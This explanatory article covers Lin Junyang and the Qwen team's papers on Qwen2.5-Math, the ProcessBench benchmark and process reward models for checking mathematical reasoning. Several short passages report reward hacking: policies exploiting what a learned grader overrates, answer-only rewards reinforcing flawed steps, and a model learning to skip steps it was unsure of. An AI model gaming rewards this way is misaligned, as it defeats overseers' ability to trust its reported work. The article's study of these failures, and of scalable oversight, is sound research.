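# Lin Junyang, Qwen2.5-Math and process reward models for mathematical reasoning

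## Rewarding answers or steps, and the Qwen2.5-Math models of September 2024

Lin Junyang, also known as Justin Lin, is an AI researcher who until March 2026 was the technical lead of Qwen, a family of large language models from the Chinese company Alibaba. Mathematics is a common test of whether such models can reason, because a problem has a definite answer and a solution takes several steps that a reader can check. Between September 2024 and January 2025, Lin and his colleagues published three papers on mathematical reasoning, covering a set of models called Qwen2.5-Math, a benchmark for finding mistakes in solutions, and models that grade solutions step by step. All three deal with the practical question of whether training should reward a model for reaching the right answer or for taking correct steps.

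According to Caixin Global (2026), Lin became head of Alibaba's Qwen project in 2022, reporting to Zhou Jingren, Alibaba Cloud's chief technology officer. TechNode (2026) dates his resignation to 3 March 2026. "Me stepping down. Bye my beloved Qwen," he wrote on social media, as quoted in Zhang's *Qwen AI Head Quits, Taking Alibaba's Top AI Staff Departures to Three* (2026). That August he announced Pragmatik Labs, a Shanghai start-up working on AI agents for the digital and physical worlds, according to China Daily's *Ex-Alibaba Qwen engineer launches new AI startup in Shanghai* (2026).

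Lin is a corresponding author of all three papers, one of the contacts for readers' questions. So are Yu Bowen, who headed Qwen's post-training, and Liu Dayiheng, whom Alibaba has since put in charge of the Qwen language models, according to The Information's *Alibaba Appoints New Head of Qwen LLM Team*. *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) lists its 16 authors alphabetically by first name, so Lin's place in the list carries no information. His name comes last in *ProcessBench* (Zheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) and *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025). The last place often goes to a senior researcher, but it does not show who designed an experiment or wrote a given sentence. The papers' claims are the Qwen team's, so they are weak evidence of what Lin would say on his own account.

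### Outcome rewards and process rewards

Suppose a model is asked how many rolls a baker has left after filling 7 trays with 12 rolls each and selling 30. It writes two steps, 7 × 12 = 74 and then 74 − 30 = 54. Both steps are wrong, since 7 × 12 is 84 and 74 − 30 is 44, but the errors cancel out and the final answer, 54, is correct.

An outcome reward depends only on the final answer, 54, so this solution earns full marks. The simplest way to give such a reward is a rule-based verifier, a program that compares the final answer with the known one. An outcome reward model (ORM) is instead a neural network that gives a whole solution one score. It is usually trained on examples labelled by whether the final answer was right. A process reward model (PRM) scores each step for correctness, and a good one would mark 7 × 12 = 74 as an error whatever came after it.

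A computer can produce millions of outcome labels from an answer key, whereas process labels require a person or a model to judge every line. But outcome labels ignore the steps, so rewarding the baker solution reinforces everything in it, including the bad multiplication. A solution with nine sound steps and an error in the tenth also gets the same score of zero as a nonsensical one.

Researchers at DeepMind ran the first broad comparison of the two approaches on a language task. Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022), in *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. They measured how often the final answer was wrong and, among solutions with a right answer, how often human annotators found at least one wrong step. A version that learned from final answers alone gave a wrong answer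 23.5% of the time, compared with 22.3% for a version that imitated human-written solutions. The difference in reasoning was larger, with a faulty step in 19.8% of the first version's correct solutions and 11.4% of the second's. Those last two figures are rough, since they depend heavily on whether one annotator or both must see the error, but a similar gap appeared when a reward model chose among each version's solutions (12.4% against 4.4%). In a problem about face masks used over two days, the answer-trained model wrote that "there are 2 days in a day", multiplied by two, and arrived at the correct answer of 12.

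These experiments, like most that followed, sampled many solutions to each problem and then picked one. Majority voting picks the most common final answer. If five of eight attempts at the baker problem end in 54 and three in 44, it picks 54. Voting needs no grader, but it fails whenever the most common answer is wrong. Best-of-N sampling instead picks whichever of N solutions a reward model scores highest. It can find a right answer that only one attempt reached, provided that the reward model scores that attempt highest. Best-of-N accuracy therefore became a standard measure of a reward model's quality, with majority voting as the baseline.

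Six months later at OpenAI, process supervision clearly beat outcome supervision by that measure. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) paid people to label about 800,000 steps in 75,000 model-written solutions to problems from MATH, a harder set of competition-style questions. They trained the base version of GPT-4 on these labels to make a PRM, then used it to choose among as many as 1,860 solutions per problem. The chosen solution had the right answer on 78.2% of 500 held-out problems. An ORM did only slightly better than voting, and the PRM's lead over both grew as the number of solutions increased.

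The two reward models had learned from different data, so comparing them did not isolate the effect of the labels. Lightman and colleagues therefore ran a smaller experiment in which every reward model saw the same solutions and only the labels differed. Step labels again gave better results at every dataset size, although here the large PRM supplied the labels instead of people. The researchers never used either reward model to train the model that wrote the solutions. Their study showed that step labels produce a reward model that judges finished solutions better, but it left open whether rewarding steps produces a model that solves problems better.

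They also argued that rewarding steps is safer, because a model that earns reward for each step people endorse is easier to inspect and has less to gain from tricks that merely produce a good-looking result. Safer methods usually reduce performance, a loss known as an alignment tax, but this one performed better. Uesato and colleagues had expected the difference between the two kinds of feedback to be smaller in mathematics than in other fields, since a wrong step in a calculation usually leads to a wrong answer. That is much less true of hard problems than of easy ones. In 2024, Zheng and colleagues had experts check solutions to olympiad-level problems, and up to 51.8% of those with correct answers contained a wrong step.

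### How the Qwen team built Qwen2.5-Math

Qwen2.5-Math appeared in September 2024, a month after the first series, Qwen2-Math. In its release post, Qwen listed models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters, in a base version and a version tuned to follow instructions, along with a 72-billion-parameter reward model. The new series solves problems in English and Chinese by reasoning in words or by writing and running Python code.

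The team calls its method self-improvement, meaning that each generation of models produces or selects training material for the next. The first corpus, used to pretrain Qwen2-Math, had about 700 billion tokens (words or pieces of words). To build it, the team trained a classifier to find mathematical pages in web archives, removed near-duplicates, and used a small Qwen model to rate the quality of the rest. A larger model, Qwen2-72B-Instruct, then extracted question-and-answer pairs from the collected texts and generated new ones. Qwen2-Math-72B-Instruct, once trained, took over writing synthetic problems and solutions. Its output, along with more material from the web, books and code, much of it Chinese, brought the second corpus to more than 1 trillion tokens. The team does not say how much of the growth was synthetic.

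Between the two generations, the 7-billion-parameter base model's score on MATH rose from 50.4 to 55.4, and the 72-billion-parameter model's rose from 60.5 to 66.8. Yang and colleagues credit the new corpus, but they also started from a newer general model, so the figures don't show how much each change contributed.

The next stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which a model learns to imitate good solutions. The team gathered 580,000 English and 500,000 Chinese problems and had its current best model attempt each of them several times. When a problem had a known answer, the team kept the top few solutions that reached it. For the many synthetic problems without a known answer, the team used a weighted majority vote to identify the most plausible answer and kept the solutions with the highest reward scores. It then trained a better model on these solutions and repeated the process. Well before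 any reinforcement learning began, the reward model therefore influenced which solutions the solver learned to imitate.

### A reward model that learned from final answers

Yang and colleagues introduce the reward model, Qwen2.5-Math-RM, as a source of "more granular feedback on the quality of reasoning and intermediate steps". Its training data came from 361,000 English and 257,000 Chinese problems, with six sampled solutions to each, or roughly 3.7 million in all. The team labeled a solution positive if its final answer was correct and negative otherwise. They dropped problems whose six solutions were all right or all wrong, since these left no correct and incorrect solutions to compare. They also mixed in solutions from models of other sizes and stages of training to keep the remaining problems from being too easy.

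The reward model started as a copy of the fine-tuned solver. The team replaced the part that predicts the next word with two small layers that output a single number, written r(x, y) for a solution y to a problem x. If k of the six solutions are positive, there are k × (6 − k) ways to pair a positive with a negative, and the training loss averages over all of them:

loss = − average of log σ( r(x, y_pos) − r(x, y_neg) )

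Here σ is the sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)), which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. When the positive solution scores 2 points more than the negative one, σ(2) is 0.88 and the pair adds 0.13 to the loss. When it scores 2 points less, σ(−2) is 0.12 and the pair adds 2.13. Training therefore pushes the scores of correct solutions above those of incorrect ones for the same problem. The loss depends only on the differences between scores, so adding 10 to all six would not change it.

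None of the labels in this procedure apply to individual steps. The baker solution with its two cancelling errors would be a positive example, and the loss would push its score above that of a careful solution with a slip in the last line. Qwen makes the same promise about intermediate steps on the model card for the predecessor, Qwen2-Math-RM-72B, but the sample code there takes one complete solution and prints one number. This feedback is finer than right or wrong, but it applies to the whole solution rather than to each step.

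An outcome reward model (ORM), trained only on final answers, may still learn something about steps. Uesato and colleagues found that the predictions of one ORM matched human labels of the steps 85% of the time and the final-answer labels 77% of the time. They guessed that recognising a bad step is easier for a network than working out the answer. They warned that this might not carry over to other domains, and their problems came from grade school, where a faulty step seldom leads to the right result.

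The effect on Qwen2.5-Math-RM was modest. In January 2025 Zhang and colleagues, from the same team, classed it as an outcome reward model. When they had it score solutions one step at a time, it got 38.9 out of 100 on ProcessBench, the team's test of finding the first wrong step. Several open models built to grade steps did worse, many of them after training on Monte Carlo labels, which are derived automatically from final answers. The shortage of step labels may not be the whole explanation. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes a 4-billion-parameter model that reached 77.7 on the same test after training on only 3,200 solutions with outcome labels. The paper attributes the gain to explicit reasoning. The model writes out its checks before it gives a verdict, whereas Qwen2.5-Math-RM outputs a score directly.

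### Reinforcement learning with two rewards

In reinforcement learning, a model attempts problems, and training makes the attempts that earned more reward more likely. To choose problems for this training, the Qwen team had its fine-tuned models try each candidate eight times and kept the 66,000 with two to five correct attempts. The team judged that the model lacked the ability to learn from problems it solved less than twice and had little left to learn from those it solved more than five times.

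The training method was Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao and colleagues had introduced earlier in 2024 in DeepSeekMath. The model being trained, called the policy model, writes a group of 32 solutions to each problem, and each solution gets a reward. GRPO computes a solution's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the solution's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation. A positive advantage makes the solution more likely and a negative one makes it less likely, within limits on how much the model may change in a single update. Every token in a solution receives the same advantage, so even a reward that reflected the quality of the steps would not single out a faulty step.

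Each reward combined the verdict of a rule-based verifier with the learned score:

r = σ(0.5 × r_m) + (r_v − 1)

Here r_m is the reward model's score, and r_v is 1 if the verifier finds the right final answer and 0 otherwise. The sigmoid term lies between 0 and 1, so a correct solution earns a reward between 0 and 1 and an incorrect one between −1 and 0.

| Reward model's score (r_m) | Reward if the answer is correct | Reward if the answer is wrong |
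|---|---|---|
| −4 | 0.12 | −0.88 |
| 0 | 0.50 | −0.50 |
| 4 | 0.88 | −0.12 |

A correct solution that the reward model scores low (r_m = −4) still gets a reward of about 0.12, while a wrong solution that it scores high (r_m = 4) gets about −0.12. A policy model under training tends to find whatever a learned grader overrates, but under this rule it can never get more reward for a wrong answer than for a right one. The rule also means that the flawed baker solution always gets more reward than a careful one with a slip at the end.

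The learned score still influences training, because GRPO compares each reward with the group's average. Suppose that in a group of five, three correct solutions have a learned score of 4, one correct solution has −4, and one wrong solution has 4. The average reward is about 0.53. The correct solution with the low score gets a reward of 0.12, so its advantage is negative and training makes it less likely. This could help training favor sound reasoning over reasoning that reached the right answer by luck, but only if the reward model scored the two differently, which was not guaranteed for a model trained on final answers.

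### What the reward model added in 2024

All the scores that Yang and colleagues published in 2024 count correct final answers. The team removed training problems that closely matched test problems, though other researchers later questioned whether some test problems had ended up in the training data anyway. On MATH, the 7-billion-parameter instruction-tuned model got 83.6% right with a single attempt, 87.1% with a majority vote over eight, and 88.5% when the reward model chose among eight. Zhang and colleagues later reported that at least one of the eight attempts was right on 92.0% of the problems, which is the highest score any method of choosing among them could reach. Using the reward model instead of voting closed a little over a quarter of the gap between 87.1% and 92.0%.

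The averages in the table below cover seven English benchmarks, with the models reasoning in words.

| Model | MATH: one attempt | MATH: vote of 8 | MATH: reward model, best of 8 | Average: one attempt | Average: vote of 8 | Average: reward model, best of 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 75.8 | 80.3 | 83.9 | 56.9 | 60.6 | 64.5 |
| 7B | 83.6 | 87.1 | 88.5 | 62.9 | 66.2 | 68.9 |
| 72B | 85.9 | 88.6 | 89.8 | 68.2 | 70.2 | 70.8 |

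Yang and colleagues write that the reward model beats voting on almost all benchmarks and models. The exceptions include two benchmarks for the 72-billion-parameter model. On Minerva Math, voting scored 47.8 and the reward model 47.4, a gap small enough to be chance. On MMLU STEM, a set of multiple-choice science and mathematics questions, voting scored 84.9 and the reward model 80.1, below even the 80.8 of a single attempt. Yang and colleagues offer no explanation. When the same model could run Python code, the reward model beat voting on both benchmarks, scoring 90.0 to voting's 85.0 on MMLU STEM.

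The reward model's average advantage over voting also shrinks as the solver grows, from 3.9 points at 1.5 billion parameters to 2.7 at 7 billion and 0.6 at 72 billion. The same 72-billion-parameter reward model graded answers from all three solvers. Perhaps it helped most when it was much larger than the solver and added little when the two were the same size.

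## ProcessBench, December 2024: testing whether models can find the first wrong step

In December 2024 Zheng and colleagues released ProcessBench to test directly whether models can find mistakes. Best-of-8 accuracy only measures how often a reward model picks a right answer, and it depends heavily on the solver that wrote the eight attempts. In ProcessBench, a model reads a problem and a solution split into numbered steps, then must return the number of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Numbering starts at 0, so an answer of 2 means the third step.

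One test case asks for the whole number n between 0 and 180 for which cos n° = cos 568°. A small Qwen model wrote the solution, which begins in step 0 with the fact that the cosine repeats every 360°. Step 1 subtracts 360° from 568° to get 208°. Step 2 replaces cos 208° with cos(−28°), using the rule cos θ = cos(180° − θ). The rule is false because cos(180° − θ) equals −cos θ. Step 2 is therefore the first wrong step, and the right output for this case is 2. The model then replaces cos(−28°) with cos 28°, which is valid in itself but relies on the earlier error and does not lead to the correct answer, 152.

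ProcessBench counts only the first error because it is debatable whether the steps after it are right or wrong. An error can be a miscalculation, an invalid deduction, a misapplied concept, or a missing condition or justification, so a solution can fail without containing a false statement.

### How the team built the test

ProcessBench has 3,400 cases, with 400 from GSM8K and 1,000 each from MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH. The last two contain olympiad-level problems. Twelve Qwen and Llama models wrote the solutions. Some started a new paragraph at every line and others wrote long blocks, so the team removed the line breaks and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct divide each solution into logically complete steps. That model occasionally changed the text, and the team dropped any solution whose final answer changed.

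For each problem set, the team chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers. Three experts with doctoral-level training in mathematics then looked for the first error in each solution. If they disagreed, the team added experts, up to a total of five, until three agreed. It discarded solutions on which no three of the five agreed, and about 30% of solutions dropped out during annotation. The experts hesitated over olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so the team gave them reference solutions.

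Even among the solutions that remained, the first three experts agreed less often when the solution was flawed or the problem was difficult. They agreed on 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions but only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH ones.

A model's score combines two accuracies. The first, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which it returns exactly the right step, and the second, b, is the share of error-free solutions for which it returns −1. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

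F1 = 2ab / (a + b)

A PRM the team trained scored 29.8% on flawed Omni-MATH solutions and 86.3% on error-free ones. Its F1 is 2 × 29.8 × 86.3 / (29.8 + 86.3) = 44.3, below the ordinary average of 58. A model that approved every solution would have an ordinary average of 50 but an F1 of 0.

### Correct answers with wrong steps

The experts found errors in many solutions with correct final answers, and the share rose steeply with difficulty.

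| Problem set | Solutions with a correct answer | Of these, with a wrong step | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 200 | 7 | 3.5% |
| MATH | 500 | 94 | 18.8% |
| OlympiadBench | 500 | 161 | 32.2% |
| Omni-MATH | 500 | 259 | 51.8% |

None of the twelve models had a notably higher error rate than the others, so the pattern doesn't come from a few weak ones. The exact shares are less certain. Flawed solutions caused more disagreement, so more of them than of sound ones may have been discarded, which would make the true shares higher. But the experts did not record types of error, and some of the 259 flawed Omni-MATH solutions may have had sound ideas and lacked only a justification.

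### What this means for training on answers

Zheng and colleagues see the finding as a sign of a limitation in rule-based reinforcement learning (RL), which rewards a model only for a correct final answer. Their data show that this method would often reward flawed solutions to hard problems. But they didn't train a model this way for the study, so the data can't show whether doing so makes its reasoning worse.

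There is a theoretical reason to expect the opposite. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs*, analyse GRPO, the group-based method used for Qwen2.5-Math. Let p be the share of solutions with sound reasoning, α the chance that a sound solution reaches the right answer, β the same chance for a flawed one, and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In a large group, the average advantages are:

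sound reasoning: (1 − p)(α − β) / σ
flawed reasoning: −p(α − β) / σ

Suppose half the solutions are sound, and 90% of the sound ones and 30% of the flawed ones reach the right answer. If a right answer earns a reward of 1 and a wrong one earns 0, sound solutions average 0.9, flawed ones 0.3, and the whole group 0.6. Training therefore favors sound reasoning on average, even though a quarter of the correct answers come from flawed solutions. The same is true whenever α is greater than β. But training would still reinforce a particular shortcut that reached the right answer 80% of the time, because its average reward would be above 0.6.

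Experiments give mixed evidence on whether training on answer rewards also improves reasoning. Wen and colleagues compared a 32-billion-parameter model trained on answer rewards with its base model. They counted a problem as solved only if at least one of K attempts had both a correct answer and correct reasoning, as judged by another AI model. The trained model did better at every K tested, up to 1,024. In *FAPO* (2025), Ding, Zhang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on answer rewards. Its accuracy rose, but the share of its correct solutions with flawed reasoning stayed at about 30%.

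These results are compatible. Suppose accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, and 30% of correct answers still come from flawed reasoning. Solutions with a correct answer and sound reasoning then rise from 28% to 42% of all attempts, while those with a correct answer but flawed reasoning rise from 12% to 18%.

Ding and colleagues then treated flawed solutions with correct answers as wrong. The model improved more slowly at first but ended with better results on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition. They suggest that flawed solutions help a weak model find its first right answers but hold it back later. This supports a modest version of the Qwen team's claim, that a model rewarded only for its answers improves less than it could, but it doesn't show that the model's reasoning gets worse. Rewarding the proportion of correct steps before the first error also caused a problem, because the model learned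 to skip steps it was unsure of.

The share of flawed solutions that earn reward is also a poor measure of the harm to training, so the 51.8% figure can't be converted into an estimate of that harm. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of errors in automatic checks, concludes that the kind of error matters more than how often errors occur. Random errors mostly slow learning, while errors that a model can learn to trigger may stall training or make it collapse. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) reports a programming experiment in which models were trained against tests that accepted some wrong programs. The models still improved, and the amount of reward going to wrong programs did not grow.

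### How well models found the errors

The team tested five existing open PRMs, one of its own, and general language models prompted to act as critics. The table gives F1 scores for some of them.

| Model | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B (lowest open PRM) | 38.8 | 33.8 | 16.9 | 16.9 | 26.6 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B (highest open PRM) | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
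| Qwen2.5-Math, 72B (instruction-tuned) | 65.8 | 52.1 | 32.5 | 31.7 | 45.5 |
| The team's PRM, trained on human labels | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| GPT-4o | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

The open PRMs did worst on the olympiad-level problems. The three with the lowest averages were trained on Monte Carlo labels, which are least reliable on problems where flawed solutions often reach the correct answer. The team trained its own PRM on PRM800K, the human step labels that Lightman and colleagues had published. Although those labels covered only MATH problems, this PRM's scores fell much less on the harder sets.

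Models that were good at solving problems were not necessarily good at finding errors in solutions. Qwen2.5-Math-72B-Instruct averaged 45.5, while the general-purpose Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct averaged 61.2. On Omni-MATH, the math-specialized model recognized 96.3% of the error-free solutions but located the error in only 19.0% of the flawed ones.

QwQ-32B-Preview, an experimental reasoning model that Qwen had released in November 2024, had the best score among open models, 71.5. Zheng and colleagues call it competitive with GPT-4o, but its score came from a majority vote over eight responses, whereas GPT-4o's came from one. With a single response, produced by always choosing the most likely next token, QwQ-32B-Preview averaged about 49. That is below GPT-4o and below Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, which averaged about 58 under the same conditions. OpenAI's o1-mini reached 87.9 with one response.

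Reasoning models from early 2025 closed most of the gap to o1-mini. Feng, Chen and colleagues measured ProcessBench scores of 83.5 for DeepSeek-R1 and 83.7 for QwQ-32B, the successor to the preview model (*Is PRM Necessary?*, 2025). They also trained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on answer rewards alone, and its ProcessBench scores rose with its accuracy. So training on answers can improve a model's ability to find wrong steps, which is further evidence against a simple reading of the Qwen team's claim about RL.

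The same models were much less reliable when they judged their own work on hard problems. On one olympiad problem, Feng and colleagues had QwQ-32B check 64 of its own solutions. It approved 55, of which two were correct. DeepSeek-R1 approved 39 of its own solutions to the same problem, of which 10 were correct.

### Scalable oversight and harder tests

Zheng and colleagues present ProcessBench as a step towards scalable oversight, the supervision of AI systems on tasks that people find hard to check unaided. If a model could reliably find the first wrong step, a person could check that step instead of the whole solution. Even trained mathematicians hesitated during annotation when they had no reference solution, which showed the need for such help.

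The benchmark includes only cases on which people could agree when given a reference solution, and the team acknowledges that the discarded solutions may include especially hard problems. A high score therefore shows that a model can match human judgment on cases people can check reliably, but not whether it would be reliable beyond them.

Later benchmarks tried to cover more kinds of error and harder problems. For *PRMBench* (2025), Song, Su and colleagues had GPT-4o insert errors into correct solutions from PRM800K. The benchmark has 6,216 cases in nine categories, including redundant steps, circular reasoning and missing conditions, with a label on every step. Gemini-2-Thinking, the best model in their main comparison, scored 68.8, compared with 63.6 for QwQ-32B-Preview and 83.8 for people. These scores aren't comparable with ProcessBench's because they are calculated differently. Another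 difficulty is that many PRMs were trained on PRM800K, the source of PRMBench's solutions. *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026) leaves such models out of its PRMBench comparison.

Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *Hard2Verify*, criticize both benchmarks. They argue that the errors GPT-4o inserts may not resemble the ones models make naturally. They also count only about 10% of ProcessBench's questions as open-ended, so a critic that already knows the final answer may not need to examine the steps closely. Their own test has 200 solutions that GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 wrote to recent competition problems, most of them open-ended. Experts graded all 1,860 steps and marked a step wrong if it depended on an earlier mistake. ProcessBench avoids having to decide how to grade such steps by asking only for the first error.

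On the new test, GPT-5 got an F1 of 69.7 for finding the first error, o3 got 57.3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro got 52.5. Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct got 2.5, down from an average of 58.0 on ProcessBench, and the Qwen team's later 72-billion-parameter PRM fell from 78.3 to 37.3. The weaker critics approved nearly every step. Much stronger models have appeared since these 2025 ones, so the scores are better evidence of how much harder the new test is than of what AI critics can do now.

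Some of the difficulty came from how ProcessBench poses the task. When Pandit and colleagues asked for a verdict on every step and took the first one marked wrong, GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7 and Gemini 2.5 Pro's from 52.5 to 62.8, although several weaker models did worse. They also had GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 grade their own solutions. Each model generally judged a larger share of steps correctly than it had written correctly, which makes the researchers optimistic about AI checking. This is a weak test, however, because a critic could match the solver's share by approving every step.

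## What the Qwen team learned from building process reward models, January 2025

A month after ProcessBench, Zhang and colleagues described how the Qwen team had built its own PRMs, starting with a failed attempt. To avoid paying people to label steps, the team followed Math-Shepherd, a 2024 method that derives step labels from final answers using Monte Carlo estimation. A model continues a solution several times from a given step, and the step's label depends on how many continuations reach the known answer.

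The team gathered about 500,000 problems with known answers, sampled six to eight solutions to each from its own math models, and had a Qwen2.5-Math model write eight continuations from every step. A hard label is 1 if any continuation reaches the right answer and 0 if none does. A soft label is the share of continuations that reach it. A step with three successful continuations therefore gets a hard label of 1 and a soft label of 0.375. The team trained one PRM on hard labels and another on soft labels, and compared them with its PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. All three started as copies of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct and gave a score at the end of each step.

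To choose among eight solutions, the team multiplied each solution's step scores and picked the solution with the highest product. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the hard-label PRM picked a right answer 65.5% of the time and the soft-label PRM 64.4%, while majority voting reached 66.2%. On ProcessBench, both PRMs scored 40.2. A PRM trained on human labels scored 56.5 with less than a tenth as much data.

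The Monte Carlo PRMs did well on easy problems but badly on hard ones. On GSM8K, the hard-label PRM scored 77.0 and the human-label PRM 68.2, but on OlympiadBench the hard-label PRM scored 17.9 and the human-label PRM 50.7. On OlympiadBench, the hard-label PRM located the error in 13.2% of flawed solutions and wrongly flagged errors in 72% of the error-free ones.

### What Monte Carlo labels measure

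Zhang and colleagues concluded that Monte Carlo estimation measures the chance of later reaching the right answer, whereas a PRM should judge whether the current step is correct. Training on Monte Carlo labels produces something close to a value model, which is a model that predicts later success.

A wrong step can still lead to the right answer if a continuation corrects the mistake or makes a second mistake that cancels it. In the baker problem, the step 7 × 12 = 74 gets a hard label of 1 if even one of eight continuations then writes 74 − 30 = 54. A correct step can get a 0 if the rest of the problem is too hard for the model that writes the continuations.

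Both errors can be common. If each continuation succeeds with probability p, the chance of a hard label of 1 is:

1 − (1 − p)^8

Suppose a step is correct but the remaining problem is so hard that only 5% of continuations reach the right answer. With eight continuations, the step gets a 1 about 34% of the time. A wrong step that the model recovers from in 20% of continuations gets a 1 about 83% of the time. With 64 continuations, the correct step would get a 1 about 96% of the time, but the wrong step would almost always get one too. In the conference version of the paper, Zhang and colleagues likewise say that more continuations reduce random variation but can't remove right answers reached through wrong steps.

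A stricter cutoff didn't help either. When the team required more than 7/8 of the continuations to succeed before it called a step correct, the ProcessBench score fell from 40.2 to 29.5. A higher cutoff catches some wrong steps that the continuations recovered from by luck, but it also labels correct steps in hard problems as wrong.

### Comparing sources of labels

The team then compared Monte Carlo labels with labels from PRM800K and from LLM-as-a-judge, in which Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct read each solution paragraph by paragraph, wrote an analysis, and stopped at the first error. The table separately lists how often each PRM located the error in ProcessBench solutions that had a wrong step but a correct final answer.

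| Source of labels | Training examples | ProcessBench F1 | Errors located despite a correct answer (%) | Best-of-8 accuracy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo, Math-Shepherd's data | 440,000 | 28.9 | 3.8 | 64.3 |
| Monte Carlo, the team's data | 860,000 | 40.1 | 22.2 | 65.9 |
| LLM-as-a-judge, the team's data | 860,000 | 46.5 | 26.2 | 65.3 |
| Human labels, PRM800K | 264,000 | 56.5 | 38.2 | 64.9 |

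On ProcessBench, human labels did best and Monte Carlo labels worst. In the last three rows, the order is reversed for best-of-8 accuracy, but the differences are only about a point.

The fairest comparison is between the team's Monte Carlo labels and the judge's, since both covered the same 860,000 solutions. The model trained on the judge's labels scored 6.4 points higher on ProcessBench, though it scored lower on GSM8K (60.9 against 74.0). The human labels covered different problems and solutions, which may explain some of their advantage.

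### Consensus filtering

Human labels are expensive, so the team looked for a way to clean up the automatic ones. Its method, consensus filtering, keeps a solution only if Monte Carlo estimation and the judge agree on where the first error is. This left about 350,000 of the 860,000 examples. A PRM trained on them scored 46.3 on ProcessBench, compared with 40.1 for one trained on unfiltered Monte Carlo labels and 46.5 for one trained on the judge's labels for the full set.

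The team presents this as a gain in data efficiency. Filtering reduces the compute needed for training but not the work of labeling, because both methods must still label every example before the filter can compare their labels.

The team got the larger gain by filtering 3 million examples down to 1.5 million. Before filtering, hard and soft labels had tied at 40.2 on ProcessBench. Afterwards, hard labels scored 66.5 and soft labels 49.3. Hard labels also scored higher at best-of-8, by 67.2 to 65.4.

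The step with three successful continuations out of eight shows why. If the judge also finds no error in it, the step is probably correct, and its hard label is 1. Its soft label is still 0.375, so the PRM learns to give a correct step a low score. Soft labels therefore make correct steps in hard problems harder to distinguish from errors. Zhang and colleagues think the unfiltered labels were so noisy that they hid this difference between hard and soft labels.

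These experiments strongly support filtering Monte Carlo labels. It is less clear whether Monte Carlo estimation adds anything to the judge, since the judge's labels alone did just as well at 860,000 examples. The team did not report a PRM trained only on the judge's labels at the 3-million scale, where the filtered hard labels did so well.

### Why best-of-N can mislead

The reversed rankings led Zhang and colleagues to question best-of-N as a test of PRMs, because it counts only final answers. The team checked by hand a sample of Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct solutions with correct answers. The share containing a wrong step rose from 5.1% on GSM8K to 43.4% on Omni-MATH. A PRM should give such solutions low scores, but it may then pick a solution with a wrong answer, which lowers its best-of-N score.

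A PRM that misses an error in a solution with a correct final answer benefits in best-of-8 evaluation, because approving that solution counts as a success. Every other open PRM the team tested located fewer than half of the errors in ProcessBench solutions with correct answers. Good best-of-8 results can therefore make such models seem better at checking reasoning than they are.

Zhang and colleagues also found signs that some PRMs mostly grade the final answer. A solution's score is the product of its step scores, so the lowest-scoring step strongly influences which solution is chosen. For four open PRMs, the lowest-scoring step was the last one, which usually states the answer, in more than 40% of solutions. The share was 54.6% for EurusPRM-Stage1 and about 18% for each of the PRMs that the Qwen team eventually released. Zhang and colleagues attribute the problem to developers' habit of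 optimizing PRMs for best-of-N, but they did not test this by training a model with and without that goal.

The share is also a poor guide to quality. It was only 9.8% for the PRM that the team trained on Math-Shepherd's data, yet that PRM scored just 28.9 on ProcessBench. A low score on the last step may also be correct, if the solution goes wrong there.

The right way to combine a PRM's step scores also depends on what they estimate. If each score is the probability that one step is correct, multiplying them makes sense. But a Monte Carlo PRM estimates the chance of eventual success, and its estimate after the last step already accounts for the earlier steps. If it gives 0.5 after each of four steps, the product is about 0.06, even though the estimated chance of success was 0.5 throughout.

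When the team used only the last score, the hard-label PRM from the failed first attempt rose from 65.5 to 66.9 at best-of-8, slightly above majority voting. So its earlier loss to voting was partly due to how the team combined the scores. That doesn't explain its poor ProcessBench result, since ProcessBench doesn't combine scores. Zhang and colleagues add that relying on the last score departs from the original purpose of a PRM, because it amounts to grading the solution as a whole.

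### The released models and their limits

The team released two PRMs, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B and Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, trained on hard labels after consensus filtering. On ProcessBench, the 7B model scored 73.5 and the 72B model scored 78.3. Both beat GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview, but neither beat o1-mini. In its release post, Qwen linked automatic error detection to scalable oversight.

The 7-billion- and 72-billion-parameter models were also better at spotting flawed reasoning behind a correct answer. Across the 521 such cases in ProcessBench, the smaller model located the error in about 56% and the larger in about 66%, compared with about 33% for the PRM trained on human labels.

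The case for PRMs is weaker when the goal is only to pick a correct answer. The table compares the new models with Qwen2.5-Math-RM-72B, the team's earlier reward model, which learned only from final answers. The best-of-8 columns average the same seven benchmarks, while the best-of-64 column averages a different, harder set of six.

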